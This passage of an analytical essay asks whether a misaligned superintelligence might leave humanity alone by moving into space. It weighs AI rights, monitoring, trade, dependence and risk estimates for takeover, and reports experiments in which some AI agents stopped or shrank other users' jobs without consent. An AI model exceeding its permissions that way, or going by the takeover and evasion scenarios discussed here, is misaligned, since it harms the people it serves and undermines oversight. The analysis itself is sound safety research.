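The package is also poorly suited to an AI that lives apart. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs improve or copy themselves freely, or have full privacy, because these could shift the balance of power or conceal a shift. An AI in the asteroid belt could improve itself, copy itself and act in private, out of reach of any court. They also suggest that humans could deter an attack with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips. That might deter an AI that got its chips from Earth, but one with its own chip factories in space would have little to lose.

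One objection is that AIs might use their rights to get rich, then use their wealth to become strong enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein would respond with legal duties, including disclosure of how AIs used their computing power, and heavy penalties for unsupervised self-improvement. They add that war is practically certain in their model without rights, so rights could at worst delay it, though they concede that a delayed war might be harder for humans to win. Much of this defence assumes that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and if war was already unlikely, rights that made AIs more powerful could do more harm than good.

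They accept that rights would make no difference with an AI that could defeat humanity at almost no loss to itself and gained nothing from trade. "We are dead either way," they write. They think not every superintelligence would be that powerful. But the separation argument has to cover one that is, since an AI with the resources of the solar system might well be.

### Mutual monitoring

Monitoring would help most with the first of Fearon's two causes of war, disagreement about who would win. Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreement between humans and AIs. Test scores can't be converted into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war, and humans may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Better measurements of AI abilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games could bring the two sides' estimates closer.

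In the example with the two decades, however, both sides already know the odds exactly. More accurate information could even make matters worse, by showing humans that they could win only in the next few years.

Monitoring would have to enforce a limit on the AI's growth to solve the commitment problem. Goldstein recommends such limits, but human inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden factory or program designed by something much more intelligent than themselves. The AI would want to inspect human laboratories too, because it would find a human promise not to build a rival just as hard to trust. It could carry out inspections far better than humans could, so monitoring would probably reassure the AI more than it would reassure humans.

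AIs may have another way to make promises believable. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) notes that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. For instance, an AI might alter its own goals so that it would want to leave humans their 30 units even after it could take them. That would remove the reason for war in the example if humans could verify the change. At present, humans can't read a model's goals from its internals, so they would have to trust the AI's own account, though other AIs might be better able to check it.

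### A race among AIs

If there are several AIs, they may fear each other more than they fear humans. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that growing a couple of days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a group, but can give one of them a much larger share of the total. An AI at war might therefore use up resources that humans need, even if it would have spared humans in peacetime.

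Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every week, and one of them gains two days by ignoring the damage it does to Earth. Its industry is then 22 percent larger than its rival's. If they later divide the reachable universe in proportion to their strength, it gets 55 percent instead of 50. A single AI with no rivals would gain about one part in 900 billion from the same two days, so competition makes ignoring the damage about 45 billion times more valuable.

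This could happen even if neither AI is greedy. Suppose each would be content with the light of one star but thinks the other may attack, and that each one's chance of surviving a war equals its share of their combined strength.

| | Rival spares Earth | Rival exploits Earth |
|---|---|---|
| **AI spares Earth** | 50% | 45% |
| **AI exploits Earth** | 55% | 50% |

Exploiting Earth raises the AI's chance of surviving by five percentage points, whatever its rival does. If both exploit it, each is back at a 50 percent chance, and humans have lost their planet. Slight concern for humans would prevent this only if each AI valued them more than a five-point increase in its own chance of survival.

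The AIs could agree to leave Earth out of their rivalry. They would have the same commitment problem as humans, but might solve it more easily if they could inspect each other's programs. Goldstein suggests that developers build AIs with very different designs so that they find it hard to join forces against humans, but the same differences could make it hard for them to agree not to race.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would shorten the race, but a lead of a few days might then be enough to win everything.

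Some experiments with current models show how agents that serve different people can do badly together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users competed for something they had to share. The four settings were a computing budget for researchers, a queue for merging code before a release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings made by personal assistants. In some runs, one agent acted for all the users. In others, each user had their own agent, with or without a way for the agents to message each other. They ran most scenarios 20 times in each arrangement.

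The separate agents did worse than the single agent in every setting. In the computing budget setting, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, compared with 30 percent for teams that could talk and 7 percent for teams that could not. The gap was smaller in the merge queue, where teams achieved 81 percent and the single agent 92 percent. In the clinic, communication did not reliably help, and Opus 5 teams did better without a direct channel.

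Much of the trouble came from inaction rather than racing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. AIs that stalled like this would be no threat to Earth. However, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored better overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so the interference was not simply destructive.

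Paliskara and colleagues were also able to fix many of the failures. Some teams outperformed the single agent when given a leader or clearer instructions. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent after receiving three instructions, including a rule against turning urgent patients away, while the single agent scored 84.3 percent. Rival superintelligences might have nobody with the authority to give them such a rule. The agents tested also had no stake of their own in winning and could not destroy one another. The study is reasonable evidence that AIs can fail to coordinate even when useful compromises exist, but only weak evidence that they would race or fight.

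More capable agents might not coordinate better. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports on language models that compete for a limited resource. Greater sophistication helped or hurt the group depending on how much capacity there was for each agent. The paper also cites an experiment in the same game in which larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than small ones.

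Abundant energy in space would help keep the peace among AIs that wanted a fixed amount of it and trusted their neighbours. Defenders of separation would expect abundance to help if scarcity is what makes capable agents harm each other. But AIs that feared each other would compete to be the strongest, and only one of them could be, however much sunlight they had.

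## Whether trade or dependence would protect humans

An AI that could defeat humans might still keep the peace because they were useful to it. War would stop people from working, and the loss of their work would add to *c*, the separation argument's term for what the AI gives up by taking Earth. Hall and Waser hoped for this when they argued that powerful AIs would gain from trade. Such a peace wouldn't require the AI to be kind, but the AI would have to want something that humans make and be unable to get it more easily without them.

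### Comparative advantage

An AI that did everything better than humans could still gain by trading with them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50, for a total of 76. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and both countries have what they wanted for a total of 70 hours of work.

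Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both gain if Sylvania trades hot dogs for Freedonia's buns at any rate between those two figures, and the example uses two buns per hot dog. This holds in principle even if Freedonia is a thousand times faster, as long as the two ratios differ.

The theorem compares trading with not trading and leaves out robbery. Freedonia saves one hour in 26 by trading. If seizing Sylvania's land would cut Freedonia's work by a tenth, to 23.4 hours, Freedonia would gain more by seizing the land than by trading. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth more to them than anything its owners would produce for sale.

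The theorem also assumes that workers survive no matter how little they earn. Horses could still pull carts after the motor car arrived, but the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

By a rough estimate, a human worker would be worth feeding only if the AI valued that person's work more than the work of 150 digital minds. Growing food for one person takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that are 30 percent efficient would turn the same sunlight into 3 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run 150 digital minds at 20 watts each.

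The AI would also need chips, though, and while they were scarce it might prefer to leave some jobs to people. The economics writer Noah Smith similarly argues that humans could keep well-paid jobs because the supply of computing is limited. But according to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), Smith allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, starving humans to make more AI could be worthwhile.

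Yudkowsky compares buying Earth's sunlight from a superintelligence to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault for a cookie. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to find a cheaper one. Likewise, humans would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something a superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with that light itself. He thinks it would be odd if they could.

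### Trade, tax or theft

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* considers an AI that can steal and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. If a government can punish theft severely enough, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. The paper then removes this protection and considers humans in progressively weaker positions.

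Suppose that several AIs are each too strong for any government to punish, but people can move their production from one AI's territory to another's. An AI that takes everything gets *S* at once and a smaller amount *L* in every later period, because some producers have fled. If it takes just little enough for them to stay, it gets *T* in every period. With a discount factor *δ*, it holds back if

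*δ*(*S* − *L*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *L* is 20, the AI holds back as long as it values income in the next period at least half as much as income now. People still lose zinc, but they keep enough to go on producing. This works only if people can reach a rival AI that takes less and has not joined a cartel with the others. If the other AIs had all moved to the asteroid belt, people could not reach one.

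A single AI with no rivals has a similar reason for restraint. If it takes everything people own, they have little reason to produce more, so *L* is now the output of a population that has given up. The same inequality determines whether the AI takes a regular tax or plunders. The paper predicts that a superintelligence would be patient, because it has no natural lifespan, and would therefore rule as a "rational autocrat". The AI might even commit to a fixed tax to encourage investment. The paper also warns that developers who make AIs short-sighted for safety could make them more likely to plunder.

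This is far from leaving humans alone. The paper applies the same logic to slavery, in which the AI would feed and educate people to the extent that doing so raised their output.

The comparison also omits the possibility that the AI replaces people. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI puts its own machines on the land and gets *R* from them in every later period. Taxing can be better only if *R* is smaller than *T*. If the machines yield 80 and the tax yields 60, no amount of patience protects humans, and a patient AI would be more willing to make the one-off investment in the machines.

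The paper's defence, given in a footnote, relies on comparative advantage. A superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc, such as interstellar engineering. But a mining machine could run on a small, simple program instead of a superintelligence.

In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because other AIs may soon displace it. Humans respond by producing only enough for themselves. Stealing so little is not worth the AI's trouble, so it either ignores them or pays in advance for zinc that they will make later. It pays if

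*βE* ≥ *I*,

where *E* is what it gains from trade, *I* is what it gets by ignoring humans, and *β* is how much it discounts for the wait. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, it pays when *β* is at least 0.8. Otherwise people live at subsistence and the AI looks for zinc elsewhere.

This result assumes that the AI can take people's goods but can't force them to work, which is an odd limit for an AI stronger than any government. It also assumes that the AI wants only the zinc people have already produced. If it wanted the land under the mine, it could take the land no matter how little zinc they had mined.

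All these cases depend on the AI wanting something humans make. The paper briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which it says would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. It suggests that people could pay the AI to pollute less, but a self-sufficient AI may have no use for anything they could offer.

### How much dependence is enough

Mohseni models how far an AI's need for humans would protect them. Let *θ* be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep if it had no human help. If it leaves humans a share *x* of all resources and they keep working, it produces 1 − *x* of the most it could. If it takes everything and does without them, it produces *θ*. An AI that doesn't care about humans therefore gains by keeping them only if

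*x* < 1 − *θ*.

Let *x*ₕ be the share that would make humans as well off as they were before AI. A deal can benefit both sides only if *x*ₕ is less than 1 − *θ*. The share humans receive must also be large enough to sustain the workforce and infrastructure that the AI relies on.

In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, *x*ₕ is one twentieth if the AI makes resources 20 times as productive in human hands. Trade could then keep people as well off as before until the AI could be 95 percent as productive without them as with them. That limit is fairly generous, and it depends on how well the AI can replace humans, not on how capable it is overall. If the AI produced a thousand times as much from each unit of resources, its output with and without humans would grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

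Comparative advantage ensures that humans add something, so *θ* is below 1, but for trade to protect them, they must add more than they need. Competition among AIs for human partners could raise the human share to at most 1 − *θ*, which falls to zero as the AIs become self-sufficient.

Even while an AI needs human work, many humans may have no bargaining power. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The few engineers who could keep an advanced chip factory running might do very well while farmers and taxi drivers get nothing. An AI with enough bargaining power could also pay its workers just enough to keep them working, which might leave them worse off than before AI existed.

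### Rewarding AIs that help

Human help might also influence which kinds of AI become common. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats AI systems as a population under natural selection. Copies that share weights and behaviour form a lineage, and each round of training and deployment is a generation. A copy can spend all its resources on making more copies, or spend a fraction *k* of those resources on a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour "aligned", but this section calls it "helpful" because the behaviour implies nothing about the AI's goals.

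Making humanity richer doesn't by itself give helpful lineages an advantage, because if people then support all AIs alike, selfish lineages get the same benefits without helping. Helpful lineages need a benefit that selfish ones don't get, and in the model it comes from human help after shared failures. Each generation has a probability *p* of a fault in the weights or infrastructure that a whole lineage relies on, after which most copies need someone to restore them. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability *a* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *a*, so *a* measures how accurately they target their help.

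Let *h* be a lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by the ability of humans to restore it. If humans give no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

*f* = *p*/*k* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* + *h*)/(2*a* − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. It applies when *a* is above one half.

Suppose that shared failures strike in 2 percent of generations and that helping humans takes 10 percent of a copy's resources. If copies cannot restore themselves and humans restore only those that helped, a lineage does best when 20 percent of its copies help. In an ordinary generation, this lineage grows 2 percent less than one that never helps. But when a failure comes, humans restore its helpful copies, while the lineage that never helped dies out.

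The insurance is worth buying only if two conditions hold. Targeting has to be accurate enough:

*a* > [(1 − *p*)*k*(1 + *h*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*k* + 2*p*].

And the lineage can't be too good at restoring itself:

*h* < (2*a* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*k*] − (1 − *a*).

In the example, for helpfulness to last, humans would have to target correctly more than about 85.5 percent of the time, even if the lineage could not restore itself at all. Even if their targeting were perfect, helpfulness would disappear once the lineage could restore itself about a fifth as well as humans could, so an AI could lose its reason to help long before it was independent.

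Several processes would push lineages towards that point. As the number of AIs grew, each would get less of the limited help humans can give. If protecting themselves through self-repair took fewer resources than doing so by helping humans, selection would abruptly switch to favoring self-repair. Humans might also stop judging AIs carefully, since judging takes effort and people benefit even when others do it.

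Rewards in ordinary times would be more effective. If humans gave each copy they favoured an extra *B* times its normal yield, selection would favour helping all the time as long as (2*a* − 1)*B* was at least *k*. With 90 percent accuracy, a bonus of 12.5 percent would be enough in the example. But this would work only if the AI needed something that humans could give or withhold.

### When some help is too little

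Selection may favour an amount of help that is good for the AI's lineage but too small for humans. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population grows at a rate of

*γ* + Λ[*fβ*₊ − (1 − *f*)*β*₋],

where *γ* is its growth without AI, *β*₊ is the benefit from helpful activity, *β*₋ is the harm from selfish activity, and Λ is the influence of AI, which increases as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If that influence can grow without limit, humans need *f* to be above

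*β*₋ / (*β*₊ + *β*₋).

If help and harm are equally strong, that means more than half. Suppose a lineage in the earlier example can restore itself a tenth as well as humans can. Even with perfect targeting, selection then favours helping only about 10 percent of the time. If such AIs could also outgrow humans without any human repairs, the human population would eventually fall to zero.

Lo and Zhao simulated a race between the two populations. They assumed that the chance of a shared failure was 10 percent, that 20 percent of resources went to helping, and that humans targeted with 98 percent accuracy. Humans needed the helpful share to exceed 32 percent. Under the formula, they therefore had to be nearly six times as good at restoring the AIs as the AIs were. Humans started below that level, but their ability to help grew with their population.

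In one run, five failures in the first human generation held the AIs back. Humans multiplied, their help became more valuable, and the helpful share passed 32 percent in the fourth generation. Another run with the same starting point had only one failure in the first generation. The AIs grew faster, humans began to decline, and the AIs stopped helping. Humans won the race within ten generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs.

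In the model, AIs that could not restore themselves at all could not drive humans to extinction, even when they gave humans too little help. As the human population fell, people repaired fewer AIs, so the next failures reduced the AI population and humans recovered. Complete dependence on humans is therefore quite strong protection, although it didn't prevent large declines in the human population.

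Nobody knows realistic values for most of these quantities. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from broad ranges, assuming that the AIs could not restore themselves. They found enough helpfulness in 2.4 percent of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20 percent of normal yield raised that share to 36.4 percent. They warn against treating such figures as probabilities.

The model also applies better to the years before superintelligence than to a superintelligence itself. In the model, selection can take many human generations to remove helpful behaviour that no longer brings a benefit. But a superintelligence could foresee the next failure and immediately build its own repair system.

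### A more hopeful model, with dependence built in

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, gets a more hopeful result from different assumptions. The simulations track how well humans are doing, how developed AI is, how strong governance is and how much conflict there is, but not the number of people or machines. In the model, humans and AI each supply things the other needs, with humans providing data, energy, maintenance and legal permission.

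Chakraborty proves that the system settles into a single stable state, whatever its starting point, if

*λ*ₘᵢₙ(*Q* + *γG* + *λK*) > *δλ*ₘₐₓ(*M*).

*Q* stands for the limits each side places on its own growth, *G* for governance, *K* for the penalty on conflict and *M* for mutual benefit. The functions *λ*ₘᵢₙ and *λ*ₘₐₓ give the smallest and largest eigenvalues, which here measure the weakest restraint and the strongest mutual reinforcement. The other Greek letters are weights. The formula means that even the weakest restraint must outweigh the strongest tendency of humans and AI to increase each other's growth.

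Of 1,225 starting points in a grid, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination and 7 percent to a state in which neither side gained much. AI's initial level of development mattered most, and highly developed AI usually ended up dominant. Removing governance also led to domination, while too much governance held AI back and left both sides with few benefits.

The resemblance to Lo and Zhao's 52 percent is a coincidence, because they varied chance events from a single starting point, while Chakraborty varied the starting point. Chakraborty presents the simulations as illustrations, and the percentages would change with a different grid. More importantly, Chakraborty assumes that AI needs humans and always will. Lo and Zhao ask whether that need would last, so their model is more useful for thinking about an AI that could live in space.

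### Wolves, bees and mitochondria

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism, and in some mutualisms the stronger species rarely preys on the weaker one. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk calmly through herds of grazing monkeys called geladas and rarely touch the young, which they could easily kill. The wolves are hunting rodents, and they catch one in about two thirds of their attempts among the geladas but in only about a quarter when they hunt alone. A wolf that took a young gelada would get one meal and might no longer be able to hunt among the herd.

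The wolves behave much like the patient AI that taxes instead of plundering. They have no evident affection for geladas and no agreement with them. But a wolf can't invent a better way to catch rodents, whereas an AI might find a replacement for anything that humans did for it.

People are better able than wolves to replace their partners, and they do. Almond growers in California rent huge numbers of beehives every spring because their trees need pollinating. Some now plant self-fertile varieties that need fewer hives, because they want to spend less on pollination, not because they dislike bees.

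Mohseni gives a more extreme example. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that moved in more than a billion years ago and now supply much of the cell's energy. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job its mitochondria had been doing, and later lost them entirely. The partnership's long history did not protect the mitochondria once the cell could do without them.

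Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The second reason applies to farm animals and now to most horses.

### Needing humans and leaving them alone

An AI that needs humans has a reason to keep them alive and a reason to interfere with them. It might tax them, direct their work or stop them from refusing to work. It can't move to the asteroid belt and ignore them, because it would run out of whatever they supply. An AI that can live apart has no such reason to interfere, but it would lose nothing if humans disappeared. So dependence and separation can't both fully protect humans from the same AI at once.

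Mohseni cites an opposing view from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But an AI with insatiable goals would also want land, energy and materials, and humans could lose a great deal without a war if it outbid them.

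The same assumption matters in Lo and Zhao's model, where selfish AI activity always harms humans. If the AIs lived elsewhere and left Earth untouched, *β*₋ would be zero, and humans could flourish without their help. Successful separation would therefore make dependence unnecessary, but getting from dependence to separation would be difficult.

In the example where humans need a twentieth of the resources, trade stops protecting them once the AI can be 95 percent as productive without them. Even then, the AI may be unable to leave Earth. If the missing 5 percent included the most advanced chips, a colony in the asteroids would slowly run down. So there could be a period when the AI would gain by pushing people aside but still needed Earth's factories, power stations and mines.

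The two kinds of protection could overlap. An AI might move most of its industry into space while people on Earth went on making its chips. It would then need little of Earth's land or sunlight, but would have a reason to keep the chip factories and their workers safe. This might be the best arrangement humans could hope for from an indifferent AI, but it would directly protect only the people the factories needed. Even if both sides promised to continue it, the AI would have a strong reason to build its own chip factory, because relying on humans would expose it to strikes, wars and changes of government on Earth.

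## What separation would mean for catastrophic risk

If a misaligned AI left Earth and never came back, people would still be alive and might still govern themselves, but the AI would have nearly all of the reachable universe. Some writers would call this a lucky escape, and others a disaster almost as bad as extinction. They disagree partly about how many people would die before the AI left and partly about what humanity would lose.

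### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans survive, while disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowered humans must have lost any means of regaining control, and notes that this can happen gradually, without a disaster. The paper distinguishes the two so that readers don't mistake evidence of serious harm for evidence of extinction.

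An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Either extinction or disempowerment could cause one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) loosely follows Ord and defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach.

A humanity confined to Earth is not extinct, but whether the other two terms apply depends on the details.

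| What the AI leaves to humans | Disempowerment? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, and freedom to expand into space | no | only if the AI has already claimed most of what is worth having |
| Earth alone, with self-government | partly, since people control nothing beyond Earth | depends on how much of humanity's potential lay in space |
| Earth, with a ban on advanced AI that people cannot repeal | largely | as above, and people also lose whatever AI could have done for them |
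| A reserve or shelter that the AI runs | yes | yes, on most views |

Humanity could have a very long future even if it were confined to Earth. At today's population and a lifespan of 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year. If Earth stayed habitable for another billion years, about 10¹⁷ more people would live, nearly a million times as many as have lived so far. But at least 10²¹ stars are within reach. If each could support as many lives as the Sun, a humanity confined to Earth would lose all but one part in 10²¹ of its potential. Confinement would therefore be an existential catastrophe if the value of the future is proportional to the number of lives in it, but not if a billion good years is most of what a civilisation could want.

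The LessWrong post *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* gives a similar example, in which an AI leaves humanity only the Solar System. Many people would not call that doom, but it fits Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. A commenter finds it absurd to put losing resources that nobody has or counts on in the same category as everyone dying violently.

Whether separation would be a catastrophe also depends on whether people consent to it. If people chose to stay on Earth and leave the stars to machines, few would call that a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately, knowing what they are doing. An AI that left and took the rest of the universe would have made that choice for them.

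### Where the argument breaks the chain

Carlsmith divides the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises about the years up to 2070. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or persuasion. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

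| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | The separation argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | accepts it |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | accepts it |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | can accept it |
| 4. Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | disputes it |
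| 5. This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | disputes it |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | hardly addresses it |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave results from 0.1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. AI has advanced so much since then that premises 1 and 2 should now be given far higher probabilities. If both were certain, multiplying the other four would give 9.9 percent.

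An AI could make premise 4 true while preparing to leave. Seizing 17 to 29 one-gigawatt data centres, which cost $35–60 billion each, would do a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 4 also requires only that some systems behave badly, so it could be true even if most AIs preferred to leave for the asteroids.

The separation argument is a stronger objection to premise 5, since an AI that leaves people to govern Earth has not disempowered them there. Carlsmith briefly considers a compromise of this kind, in which humans limit a misaligned AI to some contained domain and share power with it. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts the compromise would last. An AI with long-term goals that had seized power once would have reason to seek more, and would have chances to do so for as long as it existed.

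Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* identifies four ways for humanity to survive. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, the AIs' goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Separation is an example of the third. But according to Svarc's reply, *Defending Alignment*, the paper also counts a loss of human autonomy as destruction. On that reading, humanity would not count as surviving if an AI left people alive but took away their power to make meaningful choices.

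Svarc thinks critics have not shown that AIs would destroy humanity. Nation states also have long-term goals and come into conflict with people, but nobody infers from this alone that states will wipe us out. Critics therefore have to explain how conflict would lead to destruction. That is a reasonable demand, but one obvious possibility is that an indifferent AI's industry could make Earth too hot to live on.

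The effect of separation on Carlsmith's total depends on how bad a peaceful separation would be. The first five premises multiply to 0.054. Let *s* be the chance that an AI which would otherwise have disempowered humanity leaves instead, and let *k* be the chance that its departure with the rest of the universe is an existential catastrophe anyway. The total risk is then

0.054 × [0.95(1 − *s*) + *ks*].

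If *s* is one half and humanity loses nothing important by being left with Earth (*k* = 0), the risk falls from 5.1 to 2.6 percent. If *k* is one half, it falls only to 3.9 percent. If *k* is 0.95, the risk does not fall, however likely separation is.

*Levels of Doom*, another LessWrong post, argues that many arguments about AI risk still work if AIs care just enough to keep humanity going in some form, so disputing that AI would cause extinction misses the point unless one also disputes that it would disempower humans. The separation argument partly meets this standard, because it gives a reason to expect that AIs would not rule Earth, but it gives no reason to expect that humans would have a say in anything else.

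### How many people a takeover would kill

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and asks what happens to the people now alive. He guesses that about half of them die on average, and that there is a 25 percent chance of extinction. He counts it as death if an AI rewrites someone's personality without their consent.

He considers three causes. Industrial expansion could ruin Earth, AIs might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and people could die in the takeover itself.

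| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Active hostility | 8% | 4% | about 7% |
| The takeover itself | no estimate | 5% | 25% |

The 7 percent figure, which is not Greenblatt's own, follows if hostile AIs that do not cause human extinction still kill about 70 percent of people. His figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

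If the causes are independent, humanity avoids extinction with a probability of

0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78,

which puts extinction at about 22 percent, close to Greenblatt's 25. He expects about 35 percent of people to die in the other 75 percent of cases. That adds 26 percentage points, for a total of about half.

Separation would remove the risk from industrial expansion on Earth, the first row of the table. If an AI seized power and then built all its industry in space, the chance of extinction would fall to about 9 percent and the average share of people killed to about 30 percent. Most of these deaths would come from the takeover itself, and people would avoid them only if the AI left without taking power first. Like Christiano, Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people during a takeover, though he thinks an AI might spare some to keep human allies for a while.

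These are personal judgements, and Greenblatt calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Christiano also puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50 percent. With no new experiment to go on, a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* lowered their estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people from 50 percent to a third after some more thought, and to 20 percent in a later edit.

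John Clark Levin, another writer on AI, thinks outcomes would be more sharply split, with either few deaths or almost no survivors. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, so an AI would either lose early or have a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. Levin compares this to plane crashes, most of which kill either nobody or a large majority of those on board. He also expects that a rogue AI might be irrational, and so might kill people even when sparing them would take few resources.

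Levin gives a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If AI takes over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

That last number seems to depend on what counts as a takeover. We can reproduce it by assuming that every takeover belongs to the two deadlier groups and that half of people die on average in the middle one, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89. If another ten percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the figure would drop to 70 percent. Part of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from how they classify bloodless takeovers, including one in which the AI takes control and then leaves.

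The plane crash is a weak analogy, because passengers share one cabin while people live on every continent. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans and left the rest alive. But a plague cannot deliberately hunt down survivors, and Levin's point about resistance applies to an enemy that would. That point also makes separation more valuable than the first row of Greenblatt's table suggests. If the AI never threatened Earth's climate, people would have less reason to start the fight that Levin expects to end in extermination.

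### What bare survival is worth

Soares does not rule out a small future for humanity, perhaps on one asteroid that an AI has turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of its own. He has not thought much about which is most likely, because he considers the question minor compared with losing the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that humanity could otherwise reach. His main aim is to make the future of the whole physical universe wonderful.

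One reader objects that the essay starts by arguing that AI will kill us and ends, in the comments, with the claim that the outcome is pretty bad even if it doesn't. A critic replies that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Those people would reasonably be more frightened by a warning of certain death than by one that humanity will get a tiny share of the universe. The critic adds that a speaker who cares mostly about the galaxies should be especially careful to check that the warning of death is true. Similarly, the critic says, climate activists should not say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

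Soares accepts that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he means humanity will be stuck in the Solar System with primitive technology. But he thinks that outcome is unlikely, and that nearly every future he foresees after a failure involves real deaths. He also doubts that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Many say they do, but he guesses that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken.

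The critic has the stronger argument about warnings. People have to decide what to support now, though Soares may be right about what they would value on reflection. A parent deciding whether to back a ban on superintelligence is entitled to know whether the danger is to her children or to the far future. The argument about values is harder to settle. Christiano cares about humanity surviving and building a flourishing civilisation, and finds billions of deaths unacceptable whether the probability is 10, 50 or 90 percent. Greenblatt thinks that raising his estimate of deaths from 25 to 90 percent shouldn't change people's actions much. Someone who cares only about the next few decades would disagree with both.

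### Those who would welcome machine successors

Some people would not see it as a loss if AI took the stars instead of humans. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Elon Musk hoped in 2014 that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed afterwards. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He remains concerned about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

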